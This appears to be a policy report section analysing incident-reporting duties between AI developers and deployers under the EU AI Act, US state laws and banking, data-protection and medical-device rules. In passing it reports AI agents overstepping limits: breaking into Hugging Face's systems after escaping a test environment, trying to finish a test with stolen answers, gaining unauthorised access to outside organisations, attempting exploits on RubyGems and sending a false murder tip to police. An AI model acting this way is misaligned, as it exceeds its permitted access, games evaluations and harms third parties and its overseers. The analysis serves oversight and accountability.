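Neither the AI Act nor Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice expressly requires a model provider to tell its deployers about an incident. The Code gives deployers a channel for reporting incidents to the provider, but it includes no step for the provider to tell the other companies that use the model. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to warn affected users about an exploited vulnerability.

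Article 53 arguably requires a warning indirectly, through the duty to keep documentation up to date. If an incident reveals that the model judges people by their names, documentation that omits this is arguably out of date. But the duty is to make the documentation available, which a developer could do by changing a page on its website without announcing it. The Act does not set a deadline for the change or require the developer to email existing customers. Also, the documentation goes to companies that build products on the model, so the supermarket would not necessarily see it.

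A developer that sells its own high-risk system has the duties of a system provider as well, including the Article 20 duty to inform deployers. The AI Office can require a model provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could presumably ask the provider to warn customers as part of this, but only after learning of the problem and deciding to act.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, notes that EU rules do not require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share what they learn across the industry. It recommends both, along with compulsory reporting of near misses and trial arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. The summary mentions sharing lessons with "other developers", but deployers would benefit more if the lessons also reached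 them.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

The first real test of Article 55 was an incident that involved no deployer. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but it is unclear whether it was required to report this. Fischer and Presta think the intrusion arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the four listed kinds of harm. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but future incidents may not be.

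Much depends on how far the Commission can fill gaps in the law. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, but Article 55 uses the same term for models, as the draft guidance acknowledges. The Commission's guidelines for model providers count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives providers five days to report them. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had at least promised to report such breaches. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

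A court might not accept that a voluntary code can add a fifth kind of harm to the Act's list of four. Still, the Commission's reading makes more sense for models, because a regulator of powerful models needs to know when an agent breaks into another company's computers, and the list was clearly written with finished products in mind.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a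 product law built around the moment a product goes on sale.

Of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, the exemption fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at least if Sol was already on the market. It is also a little odd to describe a break-in at a real company as testing that stayed inside the laboratory. But the Act does not specify what happens when a test goes wrong in this way.

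OpenAI seems to have read its duty narrowly in other cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed the activity in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

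Accounts conflict over the reporting of a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it was in direct contact with the Commission.

A company has good reason to report a doubtful case, since the Code provides that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The act legal briefing *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has made the same point about its reporting template for the most capable models. A report can still lead to an investigation, as OpenAI has found.

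### The AI Office's questions

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information about security and other matters, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

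By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Several news reports nevertheless call this an investigation. The spokesperson was responding to a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its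 yearly sales. Stanciuc reports that it might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research, in which case it could act without settling whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

The questions made public so far do not cover whether OpenAI or Anthropic warned the businesses that build on their models.

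## Duties to notify in United States law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so most of its AI incident duties come from the states. In 2024 Colorado passed an act that would have made developers warn deployers about discrimination within 90 days, but the state repealed it in May 2026, nearly seven weeks before it was due to take effect. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state.

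### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It mainly addressed "algorithmic discrimination", unlawful treatment that disadvantages people because of their ethnicity, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

Section 6-1-1702(5) required a developer to disclose any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination from the intended use of its system. The developer had to notify the state's attorney general and all known deployers "without unreasonable delay" and within 90 days. The 90 days began when the developer's own testing showed that a system in use had discriminated or probably had, or when a deployer sent a "credible report" that it had.

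Deployers had to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and check it for discrimination at least once a year. A deployer that found discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general, but had no duty to tell the developer. Some companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the yearly checks, but they still had to report any discrimination they found.

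If the supermarket chain with the biased hiring tool had been in Denver instead of Spain, Colorado's attorney general would have heard about the rejected applicants, but the software company might not have. Even a call from the attorney general would not have started the software company's 90-day deadline, although it would surely have prompted some testing. If the supermarket had written to the software company, the company would have had to warn every other employer it knew was using the tool, as well as "other developers" of the system, which arguably included the developer of the underlying model.

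The act also gave developers a reason to ask for reports of problems. A developer accused of breaking the law had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem as a result of feedback it encouraged from deployers or users, and had followed a recognised risk management framework. Because the notice had to describe a risk rather than a particular event, the software company could have warned other employers without naming the supermarket. But the 90-day limit for giving notice was long, and a hiring tool could go on rejecting people in the meantime.

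### Why Colorado repealed it

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the Colorado AI Act when he signed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), he said it created a "complex compliance regime" and soon set up a working group to revise it. Companies also objected strongly. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

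Then xAI, the developer of the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws and that the EU had agreed to delay its own. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

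The objections in these accounts are to the act's overall burden and complexity, not specifically to the 90-day notice. A legislature could probably have kept the notice without the impact assessments and risk programmes, which must have accounted for most of the cost.

### What the replacement requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. The bill covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in much the same areas as before. The developer must tell each deployer what the system is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it.

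The developer must also notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the system's intended use, its limitations or the measures that reduce its risks. It can do this through public release notes, but only if it tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

A "material update" can be a patch, a new version, or a change to the model's parameters or default settings, if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect the system's results. An unannounced change like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would very probably count if it happened in a hiring tool. The three Claude bugs of 2025 fit the definition less well, because Anthropic never released them as updates. The repair might count, though, in which case a deployer would be notified of the fix without having been told about the bugs.

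| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gives deployers documents on uses and known limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Developer tells deployers directly about material updates | No general duty | Within a reasonable time |
| Developer tells deployers that the system may discriminate | Within 90 days | Only as a change to its limitations or risk measures |
| Deployer reports discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
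| Deployer tells the developer about discrimination | No duty | No duty |

The act no longer contains a separate duty to give notice of an incident, but a developer may still owe notice indirectly. If the software company learns that its tool marks down people with North African names, it has learned of a limitation that its documents omit, and it would have to correct the documents and notify the employers that use the tool. This seems the better reading because the documents must cover "known risks", though the company might reply that it was repairing a defect and that the tool's limitations had not changed. Even if notice is required, the act does not set a number of days for giving it.

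The company that made the underlying model will often have no duty to notify. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only in certain cases, such as when it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in such a system. It does not count if someone else builds the component into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. A company that sells a general-purpose model therefore has some reason not to ask what its customers are building, although it would need to know that to warn them.

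The act may help information reach developers through the people affected. When an automated decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request more information. On request, the deployer must give the system's name, any version number, and its developer, as far as it has this information. A rejected applicant could then complain to the developer directly. Developers and deployers must also keep compliance records for three years. Developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs, which would help anyone investigating a complaint that arrives six months later.

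Liability rules could encourage or discourage notice. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. A developer that had warned the deployer could argue that the deployer was more to blame for continuing to use the tool. But the same warning would prove that the developer knew about the defect.

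None of this would help the customer who was taking warfarin. The act generally does not cover an assistant that only answers questions, as long as its terms forbid using it for such decisions. It also exempts health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law from most of its duties.

### Three laws on the most capable models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 address much larger dangers. California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, that much computation itself, so an ordinary deployer that fine-tunes someone else's model does not become one.

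A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define identically. It means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
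- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

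| | Takes effect | Who receives the report | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with most duties by 2028 | Attorney general and the state emergency management agency | 72 hours after learning enough to believe reasonably that an incident occurred |

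*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's start date, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the state's deadline. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the deadline and recipients for Illinois. The Illinois dates are less certain because they come from MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), which was published before the governor signed the bill on 7 July 2026. In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable police or safety agency within 24 hours.

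California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no fine under the act.

### Whether deployers can send or receive these reports

California's SB 53 neither requires nor forbids a developer to tell deployers about a critical safety incident. The other two states' laws borrow heavily from California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists no duty to notify deployers among the core duties in Illinois.

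Deployers are also unlikely to learn much from the state. California exempts the reports from public records requests, though it may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined details. A deployer might read that a model had deceived its developer without knowing whether it was using that model.

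Deployers can probably report critical safety incidents to the state themselves. California must provide a way for "a member of the public" to report one, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires New York to do the same. Neither passage mentions deployers, but California's act uses the narrower phrase "natural person" in another section, which suggests that "a member of the public" can include a company. California must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

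If a warehouse company ran its robots on a frontier model and one robot ignored an order to stop and broke a worker's arm, the incident would arguably be a loss of control that caused bodily injury, although California's SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The warehouse company would know about the injury within minutes, but the law would not require it to tell the state or the developer. The developer would have to report the incident, but only after learning of it, which might never happen if the model ran on a cloud host and the logs stayed with the host.

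If the warehouse company wrote to the developer, its message could start the developer's reporting deadline. This is especially likely under Illinois's wording, because a detailed account from a customer could easily support a reasonable belief. A developer that wants to avoid reporting therefore has a small incentive not to ask deployers about incidents. California law counters this incentive slightly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and every frontier developer to give people a way to contact it when it releases a new model.

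Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This allows the developer to file an incomplete report, but it does not oblige the company that modified the model to supply the missing information.

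### The Hugging Face intrusion under state law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, only California's law was in force. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so if the event was a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report was due no later than 5 August.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the law required notification. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the event could not qualify as a theft of model weights, a catastrophe or a harmful loss of control. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but under this law that counts only if it causes death or injury.

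The remaining possibility, that the agents deceived OpenAI, requires several conditions to all be met. The agents got past their restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which certainly looks like cheating. Arnold and Llerena reply that the agents may just have used every means available, and that the public accounts at the time did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. Using a software flaw to reach the internet is also closer to breaking in than to lying.

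It is easier to argue that the incident happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the agents' hacking skills, but it intended the agents to work inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

They consider the last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes what it could do more dangerous, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties.

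It is probably more likely that OpenAI had no duty to report, because it would have to show only that one of the conditions was not met. There is still a reasonable case that it had one. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The condition also concerns risk, not actual harm, so the small losses do not rule out a duty to report.

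Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that nobody outside the company can tell whether a model was deceptive, or has become more dangerous, without the information that a report is supposed to provide. In practice, the developer decides for itself whether it has to report an incident. Reporting could lead to an investigation, while failing to report risks a fairly small fine.

California might not have learned much from a report anyway. The state's form only has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI had already made most of this public. California's largest developers must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Hugging Face intrusion could have appeared in one of these summaries, provided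 OpenAI had carried out such an assessment.

The other agent incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less well. When Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, it may have misled the police, but it did not mislead Anthropic. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal is not known to have injured anyone or deceived OpenAI. The warfarin case would not qualify even if the customer had died, because a wrong answer from a chat assistant is hardly a loss of control.

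### Federal law

No federal statute generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A developer that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

In September 2026 Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", and it could plausibly cover an event like the Hugging Face intrusion even if nobody was hurt. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. As Merken and Scarcella describe them, neither proposal would require a developer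 to warn the companies that deploy its models.

A federal law could also replace the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let developers meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Developers would then not have to send several versions of the same report, but deployers would benefit only if the federal rule included them.

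Some older laws apply to particular AI incidents. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure is public, so deployers can read it, but a fault that is serious for one hospital may be immaterial to the shareholders of a very large developer. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is, for example by concealing known dangers. This gives developers good reason to be careful about what they tell customers, but no deadline for notifying them of an incident.

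Data breaches have the clearest rules. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed, and many also require a company that stores data for someone else to tell the data's owner. Under federal health privacy rules, a company that handles patient data for a hospital or pharmacy must report a breach to that client within 60 days.

Medical devices, which include some AI software, are among the few products whose users have to notify the maker about harm. Under the Food and Drug Administration's reporting rules, a hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's serious injury must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient died, the hospital must also tell the agency. These rules could cover a radiology tool that missed a tumour, but they would not cover a pharmacy's assistant for deliveries and refunds, since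 it is not sold as a medical device.

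## Which incidents each side should report to the other

In some other industries, suppliers or customers already have a legal duty to tell the other about failures. American hospitals must tell the makers of medical devices, while suppliers in banking and data protection must tell their customers. A developer and a deployer agreeing on their own rules could borrow from all three.

### Rules in banking, data protection and medicine

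| Rule | Who notifies whom | What triggers the notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking rule | Service provider notifies each affected bank | An incident that has materially disrupted or degraded a covered service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to | As soon as possible |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Data processor notifies the data controller | A breach of personal data | Without undue delay |
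| US medical device rule | Hospital notifies the manufacturer | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days |

Companies have had to follow the banking rule since May 2022. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) explains how the three federal regulators chose which incidents companies must report. Their first proposal covered any incident that a provider believed could disrupt a bank's service. Most of those who commented on the definitions found them too broad, and many wanted the rule to cover only actual harm. As a compromise, the final rule requires that an incident has actually harmed a computer system or its data, but disruption to the bank need only be reasonably likely, so a provider cannot delay reporting to see whether its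 customers' services fail.

The provider tells the bank what it knows, in any form, without having to judge how serious the incident is for the bank. The bank then decides whether it must report to its own regulator, which it has 36 hours to do. The rule applies whatever the contract says, although FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) notes an exemption for scheduled maintenance. The provider sends the notice to a contact the bank has chosen. If the bank has not chosen one, the notice goes to its chief executive and chief information officer, according to OCC (2021). This detail is worth copying, given what happened to OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

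A failed upgrade can count as an incident under the banking rule even if no attacker was involved. So a developer that supplies a service the rule covers might have to notify a bank if its faulty servers degraded the bank's chat window for an afternoon. The rule fits much less well when a model answers every request promptly but wrongly.

The GDPR sets no fixed number of hours for the processor to report a breach, but the controller (the company the processor works for) normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to report it to the authority. In both banking and data protection, the customer may be unable to meet its own reporting duty until it hears from the supplier.

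According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a medical device manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone the next time. A hospital does not have to tell anyone about the same malfunction, so the manufacturer may never hear about near misses it has a duty to report.

Medical devices also provide the best evidence of how often people fail to give notice. Congress imposed the hospitals' reporting duty in 1990 because hospitals "rarely" reported without one, according to *Medical Device Reporting* by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In the 1980s, GAO found that 99% of the information about device problems was lost between hospitals and the FDA, a loss it called too high for any effective surveillance. But GAO reported in 1987 that, for ten types of device, hospital staff had reported 51% of the problems caused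 by defective equipment to manufacturers, mostly by word of mouth.

Hospitals probably reported many more problems to manufacturers than to the FDA because manufacturers could help. When a hospital contacted them, they most often repaired or replaced the device. Deployers may likewise be fairly willing to report incidents to a developer that will help fix them, even without a legal duty. Still, manufacturers heard about only half of the problems, and the other half included injuries.

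The legal duty did not solve the problem. In late 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that 12 had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly, according to the public radio station WCLK (2016). The FDA had picked hospitals linked to known injuries, so the proportion is weak evidence about hospitals in general. Fenske (2017), writing for the device industry, reports that the failures occurred because staff lacked training and some hospitals had no reporting procedure. The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm* adds that several hospitals left out information already in their files. Neither nurses nor the staff who answer the pharmacy's customer emails will follow a reporting duty they have never heard of.

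Those emails matter because people usually complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If AI products follow this pattern, most complaints will reach only the deployer unless it passes them on.

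### Eight criteria and ten incidents

AI companies have no comparable record of notices, but the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues examined show which incidents a set of rules would catch. The researchers drew their eight criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety:

1. AI helped to cause the event.
2. The event is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
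3. It belongs to a short list that needs immediate action: help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors consider them together.
5. It has caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires several countries to work together.
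7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems too.

An incident goes through a sequence of steps and is then classified as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, and "alert" means they should share information or offer help.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The spying campaign that used Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked network that planted propaganda in AI training data |
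| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part. They worked less well on the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, but the researchers classed both as "escalate" once they assessed the many small cases together. That seems right, but it appears to rest more on the researchers' judgement than on their scale. The researchers also wrote the criteria they were testing, so the exercise is better for exposing gaps than for measuring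 accuracy.

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that cause people to miss incidents. Some rules apply only once harm is confirmed, even when the danger is obvious earlier. Under most rules, people assess each incident alone, so they miss small harms that add up. Some rules use legal tests that nobody can apply to a company's data, such as whether an event infringed fundamental rights. And nearly all are written for incidents with a beginning and an end, which doesn't suit a chatbot that steadily worsens some users' delusions.

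Companies should adapt the criteria rather than copy them, because an incident that doesn't matter to foreign governments can still be worth reporting to the other company. The school shooting did not meet the first criterion, since AI had not caused it, but OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations. If a deployer's filters flagged similar conversations, the developer would have good reason to want to know, whether or not its model had contributed to any harm.

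### Harm, danger and near misses

Countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to an AI event when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. A deployer faces these conditions when a customer gets working instructions for a nerve agent, and it may never learn what the customer did next.

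Less dramatic events also justify a notice before anyone is hurt. Taking warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so the pharmacy has good reason to tell the developer if it finds that its assistant often calls the combination safe. The developer has an equally good reason to warn other deployers once it can reproduce the answer.

Reporting triggers need to be specific. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers used unclear rules on safety defects to avoid handing over documents. The carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem regulators had identified. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. If a contract requires notice of "significant safety issues",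 companies can likewise argue that an incident does not qualify. A trigger such as "the agent made a payment without the required approval" is much harder to dispute.

A company can learn a great deal from near misses, but they are so common that no developer wants a separate report of each one from every customer. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event.

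The FDA allows some manufacturers to summarise malfunctions every quarter instead of reporting them one by one. Deployers could report near misses the same way, sending a separate notice only for one that is new or that could seriously hurt someone if it happened elsewhere. For example, the first time a pharmacist catches a warfarin mistake at the counter, the pharmacy would send a separate notice. It could then report repeats of that mistake as a count in its quarterly summary.

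### Many small harms with one cause

Counting is also the best way to notice harms that look trivial one at a time. At the peak of the Grok incident, people generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale if assessed on its own.

Financial companies in the EU must combine computer incidents that share a root cause before deciding whether to report them. A developer can do the same across its customers. If 40 deployers each found two dangerous answers about medicines in one month, none of them would be very worried, but the developer would have 80 cases. If the usual total is 20, something has probably changed.

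Gomez and colleagues would extend this to harms that occur continually. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could similarly act on an abnormal rise in conversations that suggest psychosis, because raising an alarm for each one would produce constant alarms. A normal rate is hard to establish, however. Developers define these harms differently and hold most of the data, so in practice each would set its own tolerance, perhaps a high one. Deployers could at least ask developers what tolerance they use.

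### Deadlines and confidentiality

No single deadline would suit most of these events. If the danger is continuing, the other company needs to hear within a day or so, even if the sender knows very little. If the sender has already contained the fault, the hospitals' limit of ten working days seems reasonable, and it usually leaves time to save logs that a host or developer deletes after 30 days.

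Short deadlines work only if the first notice can be incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a deadline assumes they have already found the root cause. Arnold and Llerena favour much wider duties but accept this, and suggest a simple notice, with details to follow, when a full one would hinder containment. The banking rule never prescribes what a notice must contain, which is fine for an outage but gives an engineer little information when a model has misbehaved.

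Confidentiality suits most notices between companies better than anonymity, because a developer cannot ask an anonymous sender for logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that government agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies in the industry. A developer could do the same with its own customers, provided the details do not identify the sender. The developer should also agree not to use notices to sell a competing product, or deployers that compete with it will send very few.

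### Legal protection for the sender

A notice is written proof that the sender knew about a problem, so a lawyer may well advise against sending one. Gailmard and colleagues list 11 American reporting systems in other fields, four of which shield at least some reporters from civil liability. One of these is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish the people who sent them.

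IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends that regulation protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI's proposed trial arrangements have a similar aim. Only legislators can stop an injured customer from using a notice in court, but a developer could promise by contract not to suspend a deployer for giving prompt notice of a fault in the deployer's own product, as long as the deployer is fixing it. The two companies could also agree that, between them, a notice is not an admission of fault.

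Protecting companies that report incidents could let careless ones escape penalties. Wei and Heim point out that few systems both encourage learning and hold people responsible, because fines for carelessness also discourage people from reporting it. Protecting the report itself, but not the conduct it describes, would reduce this conflict. If FoloToy had told OpenAI about the problems with its teddy bear, OpenAI should not have cut off its access to the model because of that report alone. OpenAI could still have done so if FoloToy kept selling the bear without fixing it.

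### Wide duties or narrow ones

Most published arguments over how much companies should disclose are about reports to governments, but they are also relevant to notices between developers and deployers. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules in 2026, yet the public learned about that year's agent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

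Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring reports only after mass casualties would give governments only information they already have. They would require reports of events likely to change people's understanding of the risks, for instance because the events were unexpected or revealed a failure in a company's safety practices. They would also let governments pass warnings to vulnerable companies. Gomez and colleagues add that developers usually see a danger first and have the least institutional incentive to report it, which is an argument for making reporting mandatory.

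The Frontier Model Forum wants narrower reporting duties. It fears that broad ones would make serious warnings harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret a vague definition differently. It also expects companies to share less with each other in private if doing so could trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping the duties narrow because they would have to comply with them. But Gailmard and colleagues, who are academics, also recommend starting with a short list of severe events, as the FDA did with its Sentinel monitoring programme. Bommasani and colleagues agree, and would have officials revise the list as reports come in.

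Supporters of wide duties can reply that a short notice takes very little effort. Arnold and Llerena would require detail only about the most serious events and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Banking regulators generally do not expect to act against a bank that reports an incident by mistake. The Forum would presumably answer that somebody still has to read all these notices. It stresses that having a way to receive reports does not mean having the capacity to act on them.

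Since the Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, the dispute is largely about whether companies would use them, and the evidence is mixed. Aviation's system, which NASA runs, is a great success. American railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI is closer to the railways, since developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. That is a reasonable guess about reporting between developers. But a deployer and its developer are not usually rivals, and both want the product to work, so voluntary reporting has a better chance between them.

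Irrelevant warnings are a bigger problem for deployers than the Forum suggests. A large developer can hire people to sort messages, but a chatbot company with six employees will stop reading if it gets a warning every week about features it does not use. The banking regulators required notice only to affected customers, because a wider notice could confuse the rest. One commenter replied that a disruption may turn out to be broader than it first appeared. An AI developer could let deployers register what they use a model for and which tools it can operate, then use this information to decide who gets each warning.

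Some notices could help attackers, which is a serious argument against sending them. A popular model may have many thousands of deployers, and any of them could leak an unrepaired flaw, as happened with PHP. Bommasani and colleagues would give details first to the companies in the supply chain that can reduce the risk, and only later to everyone else. Wei and Heim usefully distinguish security weaknesses, which are risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them. A warning that a model makes errors about warfarin gives an attacker very little help. A working jailbreak should go to the cloud hosts and to deployers that run their own filters. Other deployers should get advice on what to block or switch off.

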